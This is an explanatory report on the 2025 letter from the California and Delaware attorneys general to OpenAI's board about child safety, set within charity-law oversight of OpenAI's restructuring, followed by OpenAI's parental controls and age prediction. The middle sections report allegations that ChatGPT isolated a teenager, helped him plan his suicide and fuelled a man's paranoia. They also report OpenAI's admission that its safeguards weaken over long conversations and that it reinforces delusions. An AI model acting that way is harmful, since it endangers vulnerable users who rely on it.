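# The September 2025 letter from Attorneys General Bonta and Jennings to OpenAI on child and teen safety

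## Why two state attorneys general had power over OpenAI

On 5 September 2025 Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, sent a joint letter (the September letter) to the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. They cited a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide, and told the board that OpenAI's safeguards had failed. They also linked the safety of children and teenagers to a corporate restructuring that OpenAI wanted to finish and both offices were reviewing.

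A state attorney general is a US state's chief legal officer. Voters elected both Bonta and Jennings, and the job usually includes enforcing consumer law and supervising charities. Their role in supervising charities mattered here because a charity controlled OpenAI. That charity was incorporated in Delaware and had its headquarters in San Francisco. For that reason, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*, the two officials had oversight of any change to OpenAI's structure.

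### A charity with a company underneath

OpenAI began in 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware charity (the nonprofit). Its stated mission is to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI uses that term for systems that act largely on their own and outperform people at most economically valuable work. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the nonprofit received $137 million in early cash donations, which was enough for a research laboratory. By 2019 the board estimated that it would need about $10 billion, mostly for computing power and staff, and no donor was going to supply that.

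OpenAI's nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary with unusual terms for investors. They could share in profits up to a cap, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control of the business. Investors also had to accept in writing that the mission came ahead of their returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion on those terms. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and by May 2025 it had more than 500 million users, while the charity's board still controlled the business.

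An ordinary company's directors answer to shareholders, who can sue them. That board governed a charity, which has no shareholders. Its directors owed their duties to the charity's purpose and to the people it existed to benefit, so someone else had to be able to enforce those duties.

### Who speaks for "all of humanity"

English courts began enforcing charitable trusts in the fifteenth century, and the attorney general gradually became their main guardian, according to *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets* (Carlson and Calder, 2018), in a handbook for state attorneys general. American states inherited this arrangement, and in most of them only the attorney general can take action against a charity's directors for misusing its funds or breaching their duties.

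In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, Chancellor Marvel (1979) explained why only the attorney general may sue on behalf of a charity's beneficiaries. The beneficiaries are a large and shifting part of the public. If each of them could sue, the charity would spend its time in court, and often no single person could show that the charity would ever have helped him. In OpenAI's case, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the beneficiaries whom Jennings represents as "all of humanity".

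The clearest example of that role in a disputed deal is *Oberly v. Kirby*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1991. A family foundation had sold a large block of stock back to a company in which the foundation's directors held shares. Delaware's attorney general called the deal unfair. The court held that he had the power and the duty to bring such a deal before a judge if he thought it harmed the charity and no independent committee had approved it. If he let it pass, he would in effect ratify it for the beneficiaries. But it was up to the judges to decide whether the sale was fair, and they found that it was.

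In *Oberly*, the court chose the flexible rules of corporate law over the strict rules of trust law. That helps a board that wants to restructure, and it also helped OpenAI that most of its directors were independent. But *An Open Letter* (2025), from the Not for Private Gain campaign against the restructuring, pointed to a footnote in the same judgment. Under it, a deal that clearly threatens the charitable purpose does not bind the charity, even if disinterested directors have approved it. A dispute over OpenAI could therefore have depended on whether the deal threatened the charity's purpose, as well as on the price.

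California's authority comes mainly from the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which starts at section 12580 of the state's Government Code. Section 12598 gives the attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charitable assets. Section 12588 lets him investigate whether a charity is carrying out its stated purposes, call people to testify under oath and demand documents. Section 12591 lets him start court proceedings.

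Bonta's position was that the Act also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, though a Delaware charity might object that California has no authority over its internal affairs. The recitals of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) later set out Bonta's position, and OpenAI signed that wording in October 2025, although it had left the point open that spring. In a footnote to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta dated 15 May 2025, its lawyers treated the scope of his authority and the choice between California and Delaware law as not worth arguing while the two sides were cooperating. Both questions would have come up again if the two sides had gone to court.

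Private opponents found it harder to challenge OpenAI's restructuring. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival, sued to stop it, and in 2025 a federal judge refused him a preliminary injunction. Several of his claims failed at that stage for lack of standing, the right to bring a claim. The claim closest to charity law failed for another reason, according to the pseudonymous essay *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*. The judge accepted Musk's standing for the purposes of the motion but called it a "toss-up" whether his early emails with the founders had created a charitable trust. Bonta and Jennings did not have to rely on emails, because OpenAI's founding documents state its charitable purpose.

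Musk asked California to join his suit, but Bonta's office declined in April 2025. According to The Star's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025), the office said that Musk had not shown that joining would benefit the public, and that he appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. A consortium he led had bid about $97 billion for control of OpenAI that February.

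### Supervising a charity is not regulating a product

Charity law did not give either attorney general a product regulator's power over ChatGPT. A product regulator can write a rule in advance, such as a minimum age or a required test, and punish any company that breaks it. Carlson and Calder quote a description of the office's authority under which the duty to oversee a charity does not include "a right to regulate" or a right to direct the charity's day-to-day affairs. Bonta could not use the Supervision Act to order OpenAI to change how its chatbot answers a fourteen-year-old.

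An attorney general could ask whether the nonprofit's board was pursuing the nonprofit's purpose. At OpenAI, unlike at most charities, that question bears on product design, because the Delaware Department of Justice reads the mission as including the safe development and distribution of AI. On that reading, a board that let an unsafe product reach children might be neglecting its charitable duty, and an attorney general could raise this with the board without any AI statute. It is much less certain how far a court would have applied the argument to particular safety features.

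The attorneys general had real practical tools, though these worked more slowly than a regulator's. In a letter of 6 December 2024, one of Bonta's deputies, Christopher Lamerdin, asked OpenAI to provide by 8 January its restructuring plan, the value of its assets and an account of how it meant to move assets out of the nonprofit. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* reports that he relied on clauses in OpenAI's articles under which its assets are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose". Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal. After an inquiry, the attorneys general could negotiate conditions, and could sue if that failed. Not for Private Gain's *November update* records Jennings's later remark that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

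### The restructuring, October 2024 to August 2025

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports that OpenAI planned to remove its business from the nonprofit's control. The review became public around the turn of the year, when she disclosed it in a brief to the federal court hearing Musk's case, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025).

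Under OpenAI's first plan, published on 27 December 2024, the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests, a stated public purpose and, under Delaware law, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The PBC would "run and control" OpenAI's operations and business. The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC, hire its own staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

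Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted OpenAI to be treated like Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and ended up giving more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. The Markup reports that in October 2024 he estimated that a fair premium for control of OpenAI's business would be at least $30 billion. OpenAI's lawyers replied to similar demands in May 2025 that the health-care cases rested on statutes written for health facilities, and that by then nobody was proposing to sell control.

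In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers made a different objection in the open letter from Not for Private Gain. They argued that no price would be enough, because controlling how the technology develops was the nonprofit's best way to pursue its mission. They compared the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. They also warned the two attorneys general that they could lose their authority over OpenAI. An attorney general can enforce the duty a nonprofit's directors owe the public, but directors of a public benefit corporation owe the public no such duty, and only shareholders can sue them over how they balance profit with other interests. If the first plan had gone through, Bonta and Jennings would have continued to supervise a rich foundation, but it would no longer have controlled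 the company that makes ChatGPT.

OpenAI dropped that plan on 5 May 2025. The for-profit arm would still become a PBC, but the nonprofit would control it and hold a large stake. OpenAI (2025), in *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, attributed the change to advice from civic leaders and "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. Jennings's office described its role more forcefully, as "engagement and prompting". By both accounts, the attorneys general influenced the outcome. The change came seven months into the Delaware review, and neither office had sued.

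People disagreed about how much had changed. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to approve a sale or a change of mission. In Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, the journalist Garrison Lovely responded that the power to remove directors doesn't change their legal duties while they serve. The old subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit, but a PBC's directors must balance the two, and Lovely reported that legal scholars could not find any case enforcing a Delaware PBC's public purpose. The finance chief of SoftBank, the Japanese investor with the most at stake in the deal, said that from its point of view "nothing has really changed."

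The attorneys general still had much to settle over the summer. Jennings wanted the safety mission to take priority over the PBC's financial interests, and she wanted the nonprofit to keep real control and get fair treatment on money and access to the technology. An ordinary PBC's legal form does not guarantee that safety comes first, so any such priority had to come from the negotiation.

### Why OpenAI could not simply wait

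The recapitalization is the exchange of the old capped interests for ordinary shares in the new PBC. OpenAI wanted it because the capped structure had made it harder to raise money. Investors putting in billions were used to ordinary stock, and so were the engineers OpenAI was trying to hire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in May that serving everyone who wanted the technology required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually take trillions. He wanted "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". Ordinary shares would also make any future public offering far easier.

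OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the company's structure. Lovely noted that this is hard to reconcile with an earlier Bloomberg report that investors had offered more money than OpenAI could accept in its October 2024 round. The lawyers also had an interest in making the need to restructure look urgent. The terms of the funding are better evidence that investors wanted a change. In a court filing quoted in the open letter, OpenAI said investors had insisted on terms that would release them from some funding commitments, or let them take money back with interest, if it failed to simplify its capital structure.

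Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank. According to Obsolete, SoftBank's share was $30 billion, and SoftBank could claw back $10 billion of that if the restructuring did not go ahead.

Goldman wrote that the plan needed both attorneys general's approval. That is a fair description of the politics, though *Oberly* describes something closer to a choice between suing and letting a deal stand. The difference hardly mattered because OpenAI faced a funding deadline at the end of the year. A serious case in either state, even one the attorney general eventually lost, could have run past December and delayed the investors' shares. Each month without a decision therefore made the two offices' goodwill more valuable to the company, and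 they could ask for things that no charity statute lists.

By late August 2025 neither office had cleared the new plan. On 25 August a bipartisan group of 44 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about harm to children from chatbots (the August letter) and promised to hold them accountable. Any state attorney general can make that threat, but only Bonta and Jennings were also reviewing a transaction that OpenAI needed to close within four months.

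## What the letter said and the deaths it cited

Forty-four attorneys general, including Bonta and Jennings, signed the August letter, which the National Association of Attorneys General published (NAAG, 2025). They sent it to the makers of the best-known chatbots, including Anthropic, Apple and xAI, but wrote mostly about Meta and mentioned OpenAI only in the list of addressees. In internal documents, Meta had approved AI assistants that would flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children as young as eight. The signatories also cited a lawsuit against Google over a sexualised chatbot that had allegedly steered a teenager towards suicide, and another over a Character.AI chatbot that had allegedly hinted to a teenager that he should kill his parents.

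The 44 attorneys general relied on ordinary consumer and criminal law. They argued that companies that profit from children's use of a product have legal duties to those children as consumers, and that an act that would be a crime if a person did it is not excusable because a machine did it. They admitted that governments had moved too slowly on social media. They asked for no particular change to any chatbot. They warned at the end, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." That warning covers only knowing harm, so a company could reply that it had not known what its chatbot was telling one teenager.

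The day after the attorneys general sent that letter, a family sued OpenAI over the death of their son.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high-school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco Superior Court, according to The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*.

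Their main allegation is that ChatGPT systematically isolated Adam from his family and helped him plan his death, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). They also accuse OpenAI of putting profit above safety when it launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used, in 2024, according to a Newsmax report carried by the radio station WJBC.

A court can test the claim about the conversations against the chat records, but to test the one about the launch, it would need OpenAI's internal records of how staff tested the model and why the company released it when it did. The launch may matter more to an official who supervises a charity, because it bears on whether the directors let a commercial timetable override the mission.

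In its November 2025 answer to the suit, OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death, argued that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if that count is right, it doesn't show whether the safeguard worked, because that also depends on what else the chatbot wrote as the conversation continued.

When Bonta and Jennings wrote on 5 September, the complaint was ten days old, OpenAI had not answered it, and no judge or jury had weighed the evidence. They could treat Adam's age, death and use of ChatGPT as established, but his parents still had to prove what the chatbot's replies had contributed to his death.

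### Two adults in Connecticut

In the same week as the Raines' suit, the Wall Street Journal reported on a 56-year-old man in Connecticut who had killed his mother and himself earlier in August. According to the newspaper, ChatGPT had fuelled his paranoia. His mother was 83, according to a later letter from state attorneys general (copy from the Iowa Attorney General, 2025).

Nobody disputes the killing and the suicide, but the chatbot's part in them is harder to establish. Even if ChatGPT fuelled the man's paranoia, that doesn't show how ill he already was or whether he would have become violent without the chatbot. When Bonta and Jennings wrote, they had press reports of the case but no court filing against OpenAI. The mother's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California court that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's delusions about her.

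Bonta and Jennings did not name the dead in the sentence that cites the two cases, referring only to "one young Californian" and "a similarly disturbing murder-suicide in Connecticut". Both people who died in Connecticut were adults, which some of the coverage overlooked. Financial Times' *OpenAI pressed on safety after deaths of ChatGPT users* described reports of "young people committing suicide or murder", and the summary in MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025) mentioned the deaths of several young people.

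Remedies such as parental controls and age checks might have helped a 16-year-old boy, but they could not have helped a 56-year-old man or his mother. The Connecticut case is therefore an awkward fit for a letter that focuses mostly on children. It does fit the legal theory, because the charity exists to benefit all of humanity and its duties extend to adult users.

### From Wilmington to the board

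In the first week of September, Bonta and Jennings met OpenAI's legal team in Wilmington, Delaware. *States warn OpenAI of ‘serious concerns’ with chatbot* (2025), Awesome Capital's repost of a story from The Hill, quotes them as saying they "conveyed in the strongest terms" that safety was not negotiable, above all for children.

On Tuesday 2 September, OpenAI announced parental controls and changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis. The September letter followed that Friday, so it cannot have prompted the announcement. The Raines' lawsuit, filed a week earlier, is a more likely cause.

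Bonta and Jennings had already spoken to the lawyers when they wrote to the board and its chair, Bret Taylor. After 5 September, no director could plausibly claim not to have heard that the two offices thought the safeguards inadequate. Bonta and Jennings also attached the August letter, a general warning to the whole industry. Townhall's *AGs Push OpenAI for Transparency, Child Safety After Tragic Death* reproduces the two letters as a single file.

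### The argument, step by step

Bonta and Jennings began their argument by reminding the board that its recapitalization plan was "subject to review" so that their two offices could protect OpenAI's mission and the people it was meant to benefit, according to *Too Much Chatter?* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025).

OpenAI's founding documents include the safe use of AI among its goals, so Bonta and Jennings treated safe deployment as part of the charity's purpose. They told the board that its charitable mission "mandated" safe deployment and that their offices would require and enforce it. The August letter had threatened companies that knowingly hurt children. In September, they asked OpenAI to act "proactively", before anyone came to harm, and they could ask that of a charity's directors without showing that anyone had knowingly done wrong.

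Bonta and Jennings wrote that OpenAI had to have adequate safety measures in place before it could get to benefiting humanity. In their view, the benefits could not excuse missing safeguards. Even if ChatGPT helped most of its more than 700 million weekly users, a director could not justify serious failures by arguing that the total good outweighed them. But they asked only for "adequate" measures, which is much less than a guarantee that nobody would ever be hurt, and they didn't define the word.

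Bonta and Jennings then turned to the deaths, writing that the recent reports had brought the difficulty of carrying out OpenAI's mission "into acute focus" and that "[w]hatever safeguards were in place did not work." They concluded that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was where it needed to be on safety, and that safety had to become "a governing force" in the technology's future as their talks about the recapitalization continued.

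That last phrase is vague, but it fits the review better than it fits a chatbot. The recapitalization could make safety binding only through the powers of boards and committees.

### Do two incidents show a general failure?

The weakest step in the argument runs from two incidents, in which three people died, to the state of OpenAI's safeguards as a whole.

Even the narrow claim that the safeguards failed in these particular cases needs some evidence of cause. ChatGPT has so many users that some will die by suicide in any given week for reasons that have nothing to do with it, so the fact that a person used it and later died proves little. The evidence that counts is the content of the conversations, and in early September the public knew about that only from a complaint and newspaper stories. Singer and colleagues note that Bonta and Jennings cited news reports for the link between chatbots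 and the suicides. The attorneys general did not present findings from their own investigation.

The broad claim is even harder to support with numbers. Measuring how often the safeguards fail would require knowing how many people in distress turn to ChatGPT and in what share of those conversations it responds badly. Two incidents can't establish either figure, even if every allegation about them is true. The incidents came to the attorneys general's attention because they were shocking, which makes them a poor sample of such conversations.

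Even a few deaths can point to a fault that could cause more, however many conversations end safely. Bonta and Jennings described the young Californian's interactions with ChatGPT as "prolonged". If they were right, the safeguards repeatedly failed to catch the danger, which suggests a weakness in the design more than a single unlucky reply. The Connecticut case, as reported, involved a different danger, because the chatbot was apparently reinforcing a man's false beliefs. A system designed to detect talk of suicide could easily miss that. Two different kinds of failure make a general problem more plausible than two examples of the same kind would, though they still don't show how common it is.

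In a statement carried by WJBC, OpenAI's chair, Taylor, called the deaths tragedies and promised to address the attorneys general's concerns. He said ChatGPT already directed people to crisis helplines and that the company was working urgently with experts to strengthen such safeguards. He thereby conceded that the protections could be better, but not that they had failed Adam Raine or the family in Connecticut.

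How much the weakness matters depends on how the two offices meant to use the conclusion. Two well-reported incidents are ample reason to question a charity's board, but they would have been weak evidence in court that the directors had abandoned the mission. To prove that, Bonta and Jennings would have needed to know much more about what was happening inside OpenAI.

### What Bonta and Jennings asked for

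According to The Center Square, Bonta and Jennings told the board that their teams had already requested information about OpenAI's current safety precautions and its governance, and that they expected immediate remedial action. The governance request concerned who inside OpenAI could insist on those precautions, which was closer to an attorney general's usual work with charities than the request about the product.

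The reported demand gives no timing beyond the word "immediate." It doesn't specify any features that OpenAI should add to ChatGPT or remove from it, or how an outsider could tell whether OpenAI had done enough. The teams may have been more specific in their own requests.

Three months later Jennings signed a much more specific letter, the one of 9 December 2025 that gives the ages in the Connecticut case. In it, a coalition of attorneys general asked OpenAI and 12 other companies to commit to 16 measures by 16 January 2026. Among other things, companies were to test their models before release for sycophantic output (flattery and excessive agreement) and delusional output, keep a warning permanently on the screen, name the executives responsible for safety, and open their models to independent audits, and an outsider could check most of these steps.

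Bonta and Jennings had reasons to be less precise in September. Neither office could order changes to ChatGPT, and a fixed list would have shown OpenAI the least it could do to satisfy them. As long as the review stayed open, they could look at each response and ask for more. But the public could not judge whether OpenAI had complied, because nobody outside the talks knew what would count as compliance.

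Soon after the September letter, Bonta also sought stronger powers by backing a California bill, AB 1064. It would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable of" encouraging self-harm, among other dangers. Singer and colleagues report that the bill would have let the attorney general seek up to $25,000 for each violation. Unlike the letter, it would have given courts a standard to apply to the product itself. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October.

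### How much of a threat it was

The Financial Times reported that the two attorneys general were threatening to block the restructuring and wanted safety to improve before they approved it. *OpenAI approval for transition to for-profit hinges on safety, US states warn* (Miller, 2025) similarly said that the deal could be in jeopardy.

In the quoted passages, Bonta and Jennings promised to enforce safe deployment but did not link that promise to OpenAI's recapitalization. Where they mentioned the recapitalization, they wrote of continuing "our dialogue" and of what "we" must do, as if the two offices and the company were working on the problem together. They did not make their consent depend on a particular safety improvement in any of these passages.

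Still, the newspaper had good grounds for its reading. Bonta and Jennings were reviewing a transaction that OpenAI's board wanted, and their letter to the board called safety non-negotiable and also brought up the transaction. The directors could see the connection without having it spelled out. "Threaten to block" fairly describes the pressure on them, though it overstates what Bonta and Jennings committed to do.

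Bonta was much blunter in the press statement he issued the same day, which Townhall quotes at length. In the letter, the two attorneys general had faulted OpenAI together with "the industry at large", but in the statement Bonta expressed "extreme dismay at OpenAI's current approach to AI safety". He said he was "absolutely horrified" and expected alarms to be "blaring" inside AI companies. He also said that "[h]umanity includes children", referring to OpenAI's claim that its mission is to build AI for all of humanity.

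The statement also set a stricter standard. The letter called for adequate safety measures, but Bonta now said that "[o]ne child harmed is one too many." The outrage is understandable, but no product with hundreds of millions of users could meet that standard, and Bonta soon retreated from it. On 23 September he told Bloomberg News, in an interview carried by Insurance Journal, that perfection was "impossible", but maintained that Adam Raine's death had been avoidable. This position is more defensible because it holds OpenAI responsible for harm it could have prevented, while leaving open what that harm includes.

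By then Bonta had met Altman and other senior executives, including Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business. He came away "encouraged" and thought Altman "authentically committed" to dealing with the problems the two offices had raised. He was also more specific than the letter, saying that OpenAI needed to work out how Adam's death had happened and that it should verify its users' ages. He noted that the company had a reason to make changes besides its users' safety, since he and Jennings were still reviewing its restructuring.

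## How OpenAI responded: parental controls and age prediction

OpenAI had already announced its main change for teenagers, parental controls, when its chair, Bret Taylor, replied to the September letter. The company promised the controls "soon" on 26 August, the day the Raines sued. A week later, it said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that parents would have them within a month, and it launched them on 29 September.

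The letter is more likely to have influenced what OpenAI added afterwards. On 16 September, in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), the company announced blackout hours, when a parent can block access to ChatGPT, and software to estimate whether a user is under 18. Neither had been in the plans it published on 2 September. OpenAI also said it might contact law enforcement if a teenager was in acute distress and it could not reach a parent. In August it had said that it did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

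OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing parental controls* (2025), listed the attorneys general of California and Delaware among the people who had helped inform its approach. This is some evidence of their influence, but it doesn't show how much the letter changed, because OpenAI needed both officials' goodwill and was also defending itself against the Raines' lawsuit.

### What OpenAI said had gone wrong

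Bonta and Jennings wrote of "prolonged" interactions, and OpenAI had also linked failures of its safeguards to long conversations. In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also said that its classifiers, the separate programs that check for content ChatGPT should not produce, sometimes underestimated how serious the content was and let it through.

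OpenAI was describing a general pattern and did not mention Adam Raine. Still, the explanation weakens its later defence that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help, because OpenAI had said that ChatGPT can correctly refer a user to help and then fail later in the same conversation.

The August post also described a problem closer to the Connecticut case. If a user said he could drive around the clock because he had realized he was invincible after two nights without sleep, ChatGPT might miss the danger and reinforce the belief by responding with curiosity. OpenAI said it was working on an update that would bring such a user back to reality.

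OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to users of all ages. In September 2025 it said it would soon use its reasoning models for conversations that showed acute distress. These models spend longer on an answer and followed safety rules more consistently in OpenAI's tests. In October it updated the default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. Responses that fell short of its standards dropped by 65 to 80%, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

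The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of suicide-related responses meeting OpenAI's standard rose from 77 to 91%, which leaves about one response in eleven falling short. The company put reliability in long conversations above 95%. OpenAI both wrote the standard and reported the results.

In 2026 OpenAI tried giving the model summaries of safety-related context to help with risks that become clear only over time. OpenAI reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. An improvement that large suggests the October update had left much of the problem unsolved.

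### Linking a parent's account

To set up parental controls, a parent invites the teenager by email or phone, or the teenager invites the parent. The other person must accept, so a parent cannot impose the controls on an unwilling teenager. The teenager must be at least 13 and can link to only one parent or guardian at a time.

Once a parent's and a teenager's accounts are linked, ChatGPT automatically reduces the teenager's exposure to graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Only the parent can turn this filter off. The parent can also set quiet hours (called "blackout hours" in the September plan) and switch off voice conversations, image generation and ChatGPT's memory of past chats.

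Most of these settings are permissive until a parent changes them. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists voice, images and memory as on by default and quiet hours as off. OpenAI may also use the teenager's conversations to improve its models unless the parent opts out. A parent who links the accounts and changes nothing still gets the content filter and safety alerts.

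When software detects signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers examines the case. If they find a serious concern, OpenAI alerts the parent by email, text message or phone notification. In 2026 it added alerts for signs of disordered eating, which reviewers also check, and for cases where it closes a teenager's account over conversations about violence.

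OpenAI tells the parent what type of concern it has found and where to get support. It doesn't send the chat, and its support staff will not release a transcript to a parent who asks. This protects a teenager who might otherwise stop confiding in anyone, but the parent has to start a hard conversation knowing little about what the chat contained.

Either the parent or the teenager can unlink their accounts at any time. If the teenager does, OpenAI notifies the parent, but the parent then stops receiving alerts and can no longer control the settings. The controls are tied to the account, so they also stop applying when the teenager logs out. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it blocked harmful content more strictly for logged-out users, but it has no linked parent to alert when a user is logged out.

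The controls depend on parents, who have to know that they exist, persuade a teenager to accept them and keep the accounts linked. Robbie Torney of the advocacy group Common Sense Media called the controls "a good starting point" when OpenAI launched them. A year later, Torney and Radesky wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. They also noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew how many families had linked accounts.

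OpenAI partly accepts the point. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, told Ortutay that the aim was to make ChatGPT safe for teenagers "even if you don't use parental controls" (*Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*, 2026). To do that, OpenAI has to know which users are teenagers.

### Estimating a user's age

When Bonta and Jennings wrote their letter, new users only had to enter a birthdate showing they were at least 13, according to CBS News. Bonta was encouraged by his talk with Altman but still wanted OpenAI to verify ages. Insurance Journal quotes no promise from the company to do that. An OpenAI spokesperson agreed that teenagers and adults need different standards of privacy and freedom, and said the company was working on software to predict a user's age.

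Age prediction estimates a user's age from how they use their account, whereas verification checks a face or a document. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026, with the European Union to follow within weeks. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the software uses how long the account has existed, when the person is active, how their use changes over time and what age they gave. A current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics of conversation. If the software estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT switches on the teen protections, even if the birthdate on the account is an adult's. OpenAI has called the version with these protections ChatGPT for Teens since 18 August 2026.

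In September 2025, OpenAI promised to "default to the under-18 experience" when its software could not confidently predict a user's age. By January 2026, it was promising only "a safer experience" in such cases. In October 2026, the company told Fried (*Not safe for kids*, 2026) that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that in the meantime users get some extra protections, though weaker ones than ChatGPT for Teens provides. A teenager not yet classified therefore gets less protection than OpenAI first promised.

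If the software mistakenly moves an adult into the teen version, they receive an email and a prompt to prove their age through Persona, an outside company. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but never the images. If the person passes, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops running age prediction on that account. OpenAI also requires some other users to verify their age, but it does not offer verification to everyone.

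After the rollout, some adults placed in the teen version complained that getting out of it invaded their privacy, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. OpenAI analyses the habits even of adults it classifies correctly to guess their age, unless they give Persona a selfie or a document.

OpenAI gives no error rate in its January announcement or on the help page. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the software had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. A 12% error rate would leave roughly 12 million of them in the adult version.

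OpenAI could identify more minors by flagging accounts on weaker evidence, but it would then wrongly flag more adults too. If ChatGPT had 900 million adult users a week and the software wrongly flagged 5% of them, 45 million adults would have to verify their age with a selfie or an ID to regain full access.

The 12% figure became public because of OpenAI's plan to allow erotica for verified adults on ChatGPT, which Altman announced in October 2025. A California Assembly member's office responded in a press release, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), that minors easily get around age checks and that such checks do nothing about a chatbot that manipulates its users' emotions.

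Age prediction now had a commercial purpose as well as a protective one. OpenAI's Fidji Simo planned to launch the adult mode in the first quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content*. In January, OpenAI's advisory council on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan, arguing that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to use the mode. Keegan reported in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* that people inside the company also worried that the age software would let minors through. OpenAI then postponed the launch indefinitely, though The Decoder reported that the company still intended to go ahead.

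### A 16-year-old who gives a false age

A 16-year-old can sign up as a 19-year-old and never link her account to a parent's, because OpenAI accepts the birthdate without asking for proof. Her parents then can't set quiet hours or receive alerts, and they may not know she has an account.

Of the two systems, only age prediction can then help her. Over the following days, the software might detect that she asks about schoolwork and is never active during lessons. It may take up to two weeks to classify her, and until then she has the weaker interim protections. If it classifies her as probably under 18, her account moves into ChatGPT for Teens and she receives the prompt to verify her age. She can ignore the prompt and keep the teen restrictions. If the software misclassifies her as an adult, as it reportedly did with about one minor in eight, she stays in the adult version.

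If a teenager's account isn't linked to a parent's, OpenAI has no parent to contact, even if it correctly predicts that she is under 18. If she writes about suicide, ChatGPT should respond as it would to any teenager and direct her to help. OpenAI's September 2025 plan allowed for calling the police in rare emergencies, but at the end of that month the company was still working out when and how to do so.

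### What remains for adults

For adults, the nearest equivalent to a parental alert is Trusted Contact, an optional feature that lets a user name one person OpenAI can notify about a serious concern involving suicide. The user has to set it up in advance, which someone losing touch with reality may be unlikely to do. It also doesn't cover delusions or violence towards other people.

Before the September letter, OpenAI had reviewers who examined conversations in which a user seemed to be planning to harm someone. They could ban the account or refer an imminent threat to the police. But a user can become steadily more paranoid without typing a plan. Protection for such a user has to come mostly from ChatGPT's replies, and so from the changes OpenAI made to the model in October 2025 and afterwards.

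### What independent testers found

The first outside tests of the parental controls found serious gaps. In *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, Zhu tested the controls for the Family Online Safety Institute using a simulated teen account and reported slow enforcement, risky content and problems with age checks. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers overall and "Unacceptable Risk" for mental health support.

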